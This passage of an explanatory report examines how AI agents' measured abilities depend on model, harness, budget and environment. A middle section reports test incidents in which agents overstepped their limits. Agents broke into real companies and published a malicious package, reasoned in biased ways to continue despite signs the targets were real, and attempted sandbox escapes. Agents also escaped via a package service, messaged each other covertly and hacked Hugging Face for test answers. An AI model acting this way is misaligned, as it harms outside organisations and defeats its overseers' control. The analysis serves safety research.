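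Such a large gap could arise if some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If the agent with horizons of 10 and 2 hours also fails 15% of tasks of every length in real use, because of problems such as unclear requests or missing files, it must complete 94% of the remaining tasks to succeed 80% of the time overall. Its 80% horizon drops from 2 hours to 24 minutes, while its 50% horizon drops only from 10 hours to 6.6. If more than 20% of tasks failed for such reasons, it would have no 80% horizon. Part of Naam's gap may therefore reflect the conditions of the work, although these failures matter as much as any others to a company deciding what to delegate.

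### Success at different budgets

Every time horizon also depends on a budget. If $p(t, B)$ is an agent's chance of completing a task of length $t$ with budget $B$, the 50% horizon at that budget is the length $h(B)$ for which

$$p(h(B), B) = 0.5.$$

METR's published figure is $h(B)$ at METR's own limits. A tighter limit would affect long tasks first. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours, and a tighter limit stops half of its successful runs on 10-hour tasks but none on tasks of 2 hours or less. Its success rate on 10-hour tasks would fall from 50% to 25%, so its 50% horizon would shorten, but its 80% horizon would stay at 2 hours.

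More budget doesn't help an agent that has already stopped. SWE-agent rarely needed its full budget to solve a problem, and extra tokens made little difference to Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Both agents were near the point where more budget stops improving performance. A different harness can make extra budget useful again by sending the agent back to work, as Rajasekaran's evaluator did.

Another way to spend a larger budget is on repeated attempts. If every attempt at every task has an independent chance $p$ of success, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability

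$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

METR's data suggest that this formula is too optimistic. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. If runs were independent and success depended only on task length, about 60% of sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%.

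The table compares the two cases, assuming that the agent has a 50% chance on each task in GPT-5's mixed third.

| Attempts per task | All tasks equally uncertain | Thirds, as with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 4 | 94% | 65% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 67% |

A benchmark that allowed only one attempt would rank the two agents equal, but with eight attempts their scores are more than 30 points apart. The 67% ceiling is approximate, because an agent with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 74% chance of failing six times in a row. Some tasks in the "always fails" third may therefore be solvable with a much larger budget.

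Even the smaller gain, from 50% to 58%, is equivalent to 0.56 doublings of task length on a curve with a slope of 0.6. If the gain was similar at nearby lengths, a second attempt would extend a 10-hour horizon to nearly 15 hours. That is about two months of progress at METR's latest doubling time, for twice the cost. Getting this gain requires a way to tell which attempt succeeded, such as a reliable test, and many real tasks have none.

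A person's time can be the scarce resource instead. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that measured performance against hours of human work. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they reached that result 1.8 times as fast. Comparing only the final scripts would have shown which group did better, but not how much working time the newer model saved.

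### Comparing curves

With a full curve, users can look up how each agent performs at their own budget. Suppose agent A solves 40% of a set of tasks at $1 per task and 45% at $100, while agent B solves 20% at $1 and 70% at $100. A is the better choice for thousands of minor repairs, and B is better for a few faults that would each take a programmer several days. A leaderboard that tested both at $1 would rank A first and wouldn't show that B solves more tasks at $100.

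A curve in dollars goes out of date when a company changes its prices. Using tokens avoids this problem but can mislead when one model's tokens cost several times as much as another's. Neither unit includes the time people spend checking the work, which may cost more than the agent. The harness also has to stay the same along the curve, or a reader can't tell whether the extra money or the new software produced the improvement.

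The slope of the success rate at the largest budget tested is especially useful for judging risk. If success has levelled off, spending more is unlikely to help much with that harness. If it is still rising, the highest score is only a lower bound, and someone who spends ten times as much could get better results.

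## Cyber tests in which models reached real systems

AI companies test whether their models can break into computer systems, because the results determine which safeguards a model needs before release. To find the limit of a model's ability, they give the agent a large budget and turn off the safeguards that would block such attacks in a released product. In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that agents in these tests had broken into real organisations' systems.

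### What the models were told and what they could reach

In September 2026, Anthropic examined four of its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a target machine and retrieve secret text, called the flag. The prompt described a fictional scenario and told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the exercises, which an outside partner had built, left the internet open. None of the prompts listed the systems the agent was allowed to attack. Each run took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

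| Model | Runs | What happened | How the model described its surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used a leaked login to enter a security company's database | A simulated internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, took user data and deleted an account | A real company that was part of the exercise |
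| Internal research model | 1 | Lost its target when the test shut the machine down, then broke into an outside organisation's system | A sealed copy of the internet |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Made its own target unreachable, could not end the task, then broke into an outsider's machine | Machines belonging to the exercise |

Other developers had similar cases. Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached a real organisation during an evaluation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Google confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). The UK AI Security Institute also reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and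 security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

### Anthropic's change of mind

Anthropic first described three of the incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models. The models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning, and Anthropic assumed they believed this.

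In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and judged the models' conduct misaligned, meaning that they had not behaved as the company intends. It identified two faults, biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

The strongest evidence of bias came from Mythos 5. Researchers showed each tool output from its run, without the rest of the transcript, to separate copies of the same model. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly identified only about 1% of them as real. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but rarely did so after thousands of lines of work that assumed a simulation.

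The other cases look less serious. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but rarely questioned whether it had permission to attack it. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the harness kept the run going. The internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company's name, though possibly by luck. When researchers reran it from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

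In all four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no sign that the models had a goal beyond the assigned exercise. It had never tested an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within the permitted area, so it saw no conduct this severe in its checks before release.

### Capability, tendency and reach

A chatbot's reply to a question about how to attack a company affects nothing until a person uses it, so a tester can score the reply without asking what the model would do with an open connection or whose computers are at the other end. An agent's run raises both questions, so the tester has to assess tendency (how often the system tries something in a given situation) and reach (what its surroundings let it affect) as well as capability (what it can do when it tries). The Mythos 5 incident shows how different the evidence for each has to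 be.

As with Carlini's compiler, one success shows that a model has a capability under the conditions of that run. Mythos 5 published a working malicious package and used the login it obtained as a result. A failed run would have been much weaker evidence that the model lacked this capability, because it spent most of the session trying to register an account. Some capability claims now include such conditions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says its Astra model can find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access".

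Measuring a model's tendency to behave in a certain way requires many runs and a description of the situation. Anthropic rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and ran Mythos 5 in it 150 times. In 82% of runs, the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Anthropic also searched about 141,000 real test transcripts in which a model might have obtained internet access, and found three incidents comprising six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The two rates measure different things, because the simulation always combined a stalled task with a usable way out, and a second model was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. Few of the real runs would have combined a stalled task with a usable way out. The real transcripts also came from several models, and the search missed at least one incident.

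How far Mythos 5 reached depended on the open connection and on how outsiders responded. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security companies, which install new software in isolation to check it. The repository removed the package within an hour. If ordinary users had installed it first, the same conduct by the model could have done much more damage.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) distinguishes two controls that people often group together: sandboxing, which sets what an agent can technically reach, and permissions, which set what it may do within that boundary without asking. An agent can destroy files it was never meant to touch even when its sandbox is sound, and a strict approval rule can't contain a process that has already escaped. In the Mythos 5 run, the sandbox failed and the prompt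 didn't specify which systems were off limits. Both faults were outside the model, as are an always-on assistant's lasting permissions.

The chance that a run does harm depends on all three factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{access}) \times P(\text{attempt} \mid \text{access}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}, \text{access}).$$

If a test leaves a way out in 1% of runs, the agent tries to use it in 80% of those, and half of the attempts succeed, then 0.4% of runs do harm. Closing the way out would reduce this to zero without changing the model. But how often a way out exists can also depend on capability, because a sufficiently able agent may create its own, as happened at OpenAI in July.

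### OpenAI's hundredfold result

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents had no internet access, but they could get software packages through an internal service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet and used it to leave messages for one another. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to look for the test's answers.

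The task and the reasoning budget both affected the agents' conduct. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join the discussion. OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products do, in order to measure their maximum ability, and this also made misconduct more likely.

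After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs in a production harness with a production system prompt, the standing instructions that customers' sessions start with. This suggests that a harness can greatly affect a model's conduct as well as its task scores, which the earlier crossed experiments measured.

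OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary in its technical report. They cover one evaluation, and the 100-fold drop is what OpenAI says "can" happen, not an average over many conditions. The baseline used the light, generic prompts that OpenAI gives to research models, so the ratio partly reflects how little the baseline restrained them. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so it's impossible to tell how much each contributed. Most passages in its documents name ChatGPT's harness as the one used, but one names Codex's. Gertler and colleagues cite the result as evidence that harnesses affect safety, but caution that it doesn't establish a general safety multiplier.

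OpenAI gives the ratio but not the underlying rates, which matter when a company runs thousands of agents. A 100-fold reduction could take the rate from 50% of runs to 0.5%, or from 1% to 0.01%. At those reduced rates, the chance of at least one compromise in 1,000 independent runs would be about 99% in the first case and 10% in the second. Real runs may not be independent, since in July one agent's discovery on the message board helped many others.

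The rate may have fallen because the production prompt led the model to stay within the task's limits while still working hard, or because the model gave up sooner. Only in the first case could a company reduce the risk and keep the agent's full ability.

### A disposition or a configuration

If the conduct comes from the model's own disposition, a company should expect trouble wherever it uses that model and should change the training. If it comes from the configuration, the company can keep the model and fix the prompt, the tools or the network. Anthropic's July report leaned towards the configuration as the explanation, while its September report put much more weight on the model.

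Comparing models in the same scenario supports the September view. The table shows how often eight Claude models misbehaved in two simulations. One is the rebuilt capture-the-flag exercise, and the other covers ordinary software and data work that an agent can't finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

| Model | Severe harm in the capture-the-flag exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
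|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

In the exercise, the rate varies from 12% to 82% across models, even though they all faced the same kind of situation. Training also matters. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of these eight models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked in 38% of runs. Anthropic also retrained a partly finished Mythos 5 with more exercises that reward stopping at a legitimate obstacle. The retrained model's average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

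The rank correlation between the two columns is exactly zero, so a model's rank in one scenario doesn't help predict its rank in the other, and the table doesn't show one general disposition to misbehave. Sonnet 4.6, for example, ranked in the better half in the exercise but had the highest rate of escape attempts. Anthropic's text describes Mythos 5 as the worst in every scenario, but its own escape figures don't support that. Eight models are a small sample, some of the gaps are within chance, and the columns count different acts. Still, a company that tested only one scenario could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

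Changing the situation but not the model had equally large effects. Researchers replayed the moment when Opus 4.7 found the real company, editing what the model saw.

| Change to the transcript | Runs in which Opus 4.7 continued to engage the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the system denying access | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

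Extra evidence that the company was real barely changed the model's behavior, because the model had already accepted this. Evidence that it lacked permission had a large effect, and most of what it still did after the notice was reading rather than altering or attacking. Similarly, the internal research model always abandoned the exercise within four turns of losing its target if its instructions let it report a broken task without penalty, an option it did not have in the actual test.

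A message limiting Mythos 5 to the systems named in its task stopped the model 90% of the time when the message came last in the context, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it. This is a reason to doubt that a prompt at the start of a run will keep its full effect over thousands of steps. The harness's compaction also affected the model's answers. When researchers paused the run and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems, it said they might in almost none of its answers after the first compaction and in about 40% just after the second.

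Configuration alone can't explain why models behaved so differently in the same exercise. Opus 4.7 didn't have a single fixed disposition either, since one message took it from 69% to zero. It makes more sense to describe a model's disposition as how its conduct changes with the situation. Opus 4.7 responded to signs that it lacked permission. Mythos 5 often continued despite strong hints that the internet was real. It abandoned its original route only when told unambiguously that the internet was real, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs. That difference between the models could persist after a company repaired the network.

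An experiment that ran several models in each of several harnesses, and varied the system prompt separately from the rest of the harness, would show how much each factor contributes to the models' conduct. The disposition reading would be favoured if the same models misbehaved most in every harness, while the configuration would matter more if all models had high rates in one harness and low rates in another. OpenAI's result would be far more informative if it covered several models in this way and included runs as long as the ones that went wrong.

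Realistic tests are harder to arrange. In every simulated run where Mythos 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did severe harm, the model's reasoning correctly treated the environment or the people in it as fake. A model could therefore have a low rate of harm in such a test because it is careful, or a high rate because it recognized the simulation. Logs from actual use don't have this problem, but serious cases in them are rare and private. Outside investigators may get better access. METR has an agreement with Anthropic to study the four incidents, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment and its safeguards.

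### OpenAI's pause and staged reviews

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and announced tighter controls in August. On 20 September, an agent working on an information-search task without internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company again stopped training its most capable models while it closed the gap. The agent did little harm, but the incident showed that the new network restrictions were incomplete.

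The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved this work into offline environments and had its strongest models search for ways out, including new routes to the internet. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

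In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Research relies mainly on containment. Staff use adds alignment tests and close monitoring, and public release adds protection against misuse by customers. Approval for one stage is weak evidence about the next, because the harness, users and reach change even when the model stays the same.

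The hundredfold result is also of limited help because research teams test models before they reach production. A production harness protects customers, but research teams run tests without some of those protections to find out what the models can do. Containment therefore has to be strongest in research, where a model may not have finished its safety training.

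## Agents in real use and paid work

The agents in the cyber tests worked for 10 to 34 hours at a stretch. In everyday use, a coding agent typically works for less than a minute before it stops and waits for its user.

That figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic used two kinds of data. Claude Code sessions show a piece of work from start to finish, but nearly all of that work is software. A sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API covers thousands of customers in many fields, but Anthropic could not reliably link those calls into runs.

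### How long agents work, and how people supervise them

The median Claude Code run stayed at about 45 seconds over several months, but the longest runs got longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. A run ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted, so an afternoon's work can consist of dozens of runs. A faster model also does the same work in shorter runs.

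Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless they change the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic attributes this to users watching for problems instead of checking every step as they gain experience. It acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction anyway.

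Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in the API sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Sampling by tool call exaggerates software engineering's share somewhat, because coding agents make many calls per task. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share is probably below 73%.

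A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 found that average use was 20 hours a week per user. Individual runs could still be short if people hand over many small tasks during the day.

### How much use is still chat

OpenAI sells both ChatGPT and Codex, so its data allow a direct comparison of chatbot and agent use. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups of customers and staff in June 2026. Everyone who wrote the paper worked for OpenAI or was a paid contractor for the study.

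| | Individual accounts | Organisational accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

More than 99% of individual users and about 83% of organisational users did not use Codex in those four weeks. Most people still used AI by chatting with it. Use of the two products overlapped, since 21.9% of ChatGPT exchanges involved a tool such as web browsing and about 40% of Codex exchanges involved none. Some ChatGPT use was therefore agentic, but most was ordinary conversation.

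Codex's share of tokens is much larger than its share of individual users because the few people who use it use it heavily. If under 1% of individual users generated 16.5% of the tokens, they produced, on average, at least 20 times as much text in Codex as the average user did in ChatGPT. Heavy use is also concentrated within professions. The average engineer with an organisational account generated 26.8% of their tokens in Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of all engineers' tokens combined. An agent also writes text at every step of its loop, so its token share overstates how much of the useful work it does.

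Agent use was growing fast from a small base. Weekly Codex users rose more than fivefold between January and June, to over 5 million, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026). Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that about a fifth of them were knowledge workers rather than developers, and that this group was growing more than three times as fast.

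People also asked agents to do larger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users sent at least one request during the month that would take an experienced person eight hours or longer. In May 2026, 25.6% did. A language model estimated these times from the text of requests in a small sample of accounts. The figures don't measure whether Codex completed the tasks.

OpenAI's staff switched to agents abruptly. Legal and recruiting staff generated almost none of their tokens in Codex in January, about 20% by early April, and about 75% within another month. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* dates the engineers' switch to December 2025. The median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June, while the 99th percentile was about 71 hours a day, which requires running several agents at once.

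Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, people would use it similarly wherever it is available. The differences between the groups therefore suggest other causes, such as access to files, training and what managers expect. This is plausible, but OpenAI's staff are unusual because they build the product, pay nothing for it and have no usage limits. None of these figures measures the quality of the work.

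### Freelance projects judged by people

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that somebody had already paid for or valued, mostly collected from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architectural drawings, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. Each consists of a written brief, the input files and the finished work of a professional, who reported how long it took and what it cost. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the mean was 28.9 hours and $633.

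The agent gets the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and choose one of three grades:

1. The agent's work is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It also exceeds the professional's work in overall quality.

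The majority decides each project's grade, and the automation rate is the share of projects graded 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

Evaluators reportedly agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is less reassuring because nearly all of the early work failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. However, the researchers audited every piece of work marked as a success, which matters more when there are so few successes.

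At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. In one typical failure, an agent submitted an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

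### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Scores have risen quickly since then. The table combines results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Published | Agent or model | Automation rate | Disclosed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | $30 limit per project |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Codex CLI, $50 limit |
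| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Claude Code, $50 limit |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Claude Code, $150 limit |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Highest available effort |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Highest available effort |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Highest available effort |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | High effort |

The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does. Anthropic's 9 November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), lists the effort next to these scores but not the harness or the budget. With 240 projects, a score of 41.3% has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so chance can't explain the 20-point lead over Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by one project.

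The earlier rise, from 2.5% to 15.8%, came from changes in the test setup as well as better models. By mid-2026, the testers had moved to Claude Code and Codex CLI and added a tool for operating graphical programs. Each agent had a desktop with over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent, much like Rajasekaran's evaluator, acted as a demanding client and sent the work back until it approved the result or the money ran out. The leaderboard lists no older model rerun in the new setup, so the setup's share of the gain is unknown.

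The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It had calibrated the judge on older models, where the judge and the people gave nearly the same overall rate. On newer models the judge's rates were far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while people gave it 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a polished view of a bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, and current agents are weak at operating such software. Many automated scores for office work may have the same flaw.

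Agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer, so METR's time horizons don't fit this kind of work.

### When it pays to delegate

A success rate below 50% can still be useful if checking is cheap. Suppose a job takes a person $h$ hours, the agent's result is acceptable with probability $p$, and checking it takes $c$ hours. If the person redoes every rejected job from scratch, trying the agent first saves time when

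$$c + (1-p)h < h, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c < ph.$$

For an 11.5-hour job, the October 2025 rate of 2.5% leaves about 17 minutes for checking, while a rate of 41.3% leaves 4 hours and 45 minutes. The index's evaluators needed an average of 11 minutes, but they could compare the work with a professional's finished version, which a client doesn't have. Without one, checking an architectural plan properly could take a large part of the time needed to draw it.

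The agent's cost matters too. At Fable 5's 15.8%, the expected saving is about $32 on a $200 project and about $100 on a $633 project. An attempt that used the full $150 budget would cost more than the expected saving on either. Some companies that leave a capable agent unused may have done this calculation.

The index also leaves out work that is hard to grade, such as projects that need conversations with the client, teamwork or a long wait for results. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect agents to become more useful in practice as they improve on such benchmarks. But they note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that an agent could do a whole job.

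Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the available marks. However, earning partial marks does not mean a model finished the work. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

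### Why more code need not mean more software

Programmers have used agents longest, so the effect of agents on an organisation's output should appear in software first. But a simple count of code changes can overstate it.

Suppose a company orders its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer double, and the share that the company later reverses stays the same. That steady share would be a good result, since careless work would normally raise it, though the company would still be reversing twice as many pull requests. The target would also give developers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure whether customers get more from the product.

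According to Johnston and colleagues, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) shows that large gains on individual tasks may carry over only partly to final output, because the human steps that follow remain bottlenecks.

A shortage of reviewers alone could have this effect. A team might write 20 changes a week and have reviewers who can check 26. If agents tripled its output to 60 and every change needed a review, the team could release at most 26 a week. The backlog of unreviewed changes would grow by 34 a week, and faster with a better coding agent.

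Even with more reviewers, a change may be delayed because it has to fit with another team's plans, pass a security check or wait for a scheduled release. Carlini's sixteen agents had a similar problem when they all fixed the same bug and overwrote each other's work. Companies usually avoid this by meeting and agreeing on how to divide the work. That takes up people's time, and the need for it grows with the number of changes in progress.

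Demand sets another limit. A company whose customers want four new features a year gains little from being able to build twelve. It could build the four with fewer people, which would raise output per person but not total output.

Saved time does not always turn into extra output either. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon and colleagues, 2025), which Johnston and colleagues cite, describes a field experiment that gave workers an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The workers saved time, especially on email, but the researchers found limited evidence that the amount or mix of their tasks changed.

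### Unused capability or a limit of the tests

One explanation for the gap between test scores and economic results is that agents can already do much more than people let them do. Anthropic calls this a "deployment overhang". Its main evidence is that the longest Claude Code runs lengthened steadily, without the jumps one would expect at each model release if ability were the main constraint. This evidence is fairly weak because users don't all switch models or take on bigger tasks on release day, and the mix of users was changing quickly.

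OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams are a better example, because their use rose from 20% to 75% of tokens in a month. A model improvement could not plausibly have affected those teams alone so suddenly, and the change coincided with a company-wide effort that included training sessions. Electrification is a historical precedent. In the economist Paul David's account, which Johnston and colleagues cite, factories gained little when they first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when owners rearranged their factories around many small motors.

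The other explanation is that agents lack something that real jobs require and tests don't measure. A test usually comes with a complete brief and all the necessary files, but an employee has to find out what the client really wants, notice when two documents contradict each other and know which colleague to ask. Epoch's results support this explanation because its staff know these models well and assessed them on the organisation's own work, so inexperience with AI is unlikely to explain the failures.

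Anthropic's data on why runs stop contain some evidence that both deployment and the model play a part. In 12% of the cases where Claude stopped itself, it needed a password or other access, which is purely a deployment problem. When people interrupted Claude, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or to correct it. Missing context could mean that the company had never written the information down or that the model had failed to look for it, while a correction is more likely to reflect a problem with the model.

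The two explanations also overlap in the case of review, which is a bottleneck partly because companies haven't reorganised it and partly because agents make enough mistakes that someone has to check their work. If an agent's changes were reliable enough to release unchecked, the team with 60 changes a week wouldn't need its reviewers.

A company could learn more by giving the same agent to two similar groups of teams and reorganising only one group, with better file access, faster review and fewer approvals. If the reorganised teams released much more software that customers used, the agent would have been capable of this before the reorganisation. If they produced only a longer queue of rejected work, the company would need a better agent. Usage data can't replace this comparison, because the teams that reorganise first probably also have the most suitable work.

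## What a capability result should be attributed to

The table rates the evidence from nine cases in the earlier sections that each of the six parts of a configuration mattered. "Strong" means a controlled comparison, or the plain facts of the case, leave little doubt that the part mattered. "Some" means other things changed at the same time or the sample was small. "Weak" means the evidence is anecdotal or is inferred from how the system works. A dash means the case shows little either way.

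| Case | Model | Harness | Persistent state | Permissions | Budget | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | some | strong | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's long coding projects | some | some | weak | – | some | weak |
| Retried orders in simulated services | strong | strong | weak | – | – | strong |
| Always-on assistants | – | weak | weak | weak | weak | – |
| Crossed model-harness experiments | strong | strong | – | – | – | some |
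| METR's time horizons | strong | some | – | – | some | some |
| Cyber tests that reached real systems | strong | some | – | strong | some | strong |
| Everyday use of coding agents | weak | – | – | some | – | some |
| Remote Labor Index | some | weak | – | – | weak | – |

The model and the harness each matter in eight of the nine cases. The table's entries for persistent state are all weak, largely because most benchmarks start every task afresh, so stored notes can't affect the result. Those entries show how rarely researchers have varied stored state and are poor evidence of how much it matters. People can accept the whole table and still disagree about what a score describes.

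### The case for the model

A developer trains, names and releases a model, and a customer can put it in any harness. Knowledge about a model is therefore useful in more places than knowledge about one agent, provided some of the model's ability carries over from one harness to another.

Some of a model's performance persists across tasks and harnesses. Hardy and colleagues estimated this part for each model from results on nine benchmarks, then compared the resulting ranking with rankings on four benchmarks they had left out. The average agreement was 0.79 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Ranking the models by a plain average of their scores gave 0.46. Each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, so these figures are rough.

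The safety version of the argument concerns the most a model can do. If $s(m,h,B)$ is the score of model $m$ in harness $h$ with budget $B$, the model's ceiling is

$$C_m = \max_{h,\,B}\; s(m,h,B).$$

A developer that knew $C_m$ was safely low could release the model without asking what harness a customer might build. This is why testers look for a suitable harness and allow large budgets.

But nobody can try every harness, so the best score a tester finds is only a lower bound on $C_m$, while a release decision needs an upper bound. *MemoHarness* (2026) used GPT-5.3-Codex to search for a better Terminal-Bench harness, then tested that harness unchanged on six other models. All six improved, by 4 to 23 percentage points. GLM-5 had previously scored 50%, and treating that score as its ceiling would have underestimated it by at least 23 points.

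Such searches can also find tricks that work only on the tasks used in the search. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports that automatically tuned harnesses gave no average gain on new tasks. A developer can leave a safety margin for harnesses nobody has found yet, though its size is a guess, and can test again when a better harness appears. Even an exact ceiling would measure only ability, so it would not have shown how often Claude Mythos 5 would attack outside systems, or that its test had an open internet connection.

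### The case for the model-harness pair

Every agent score comes from a model running in some harness. According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues, readers use the same score to compare models, track a field's progress and decide which agent to deploy. They regard only the last use as well defined, because the other two require information that leaderboards leave out.

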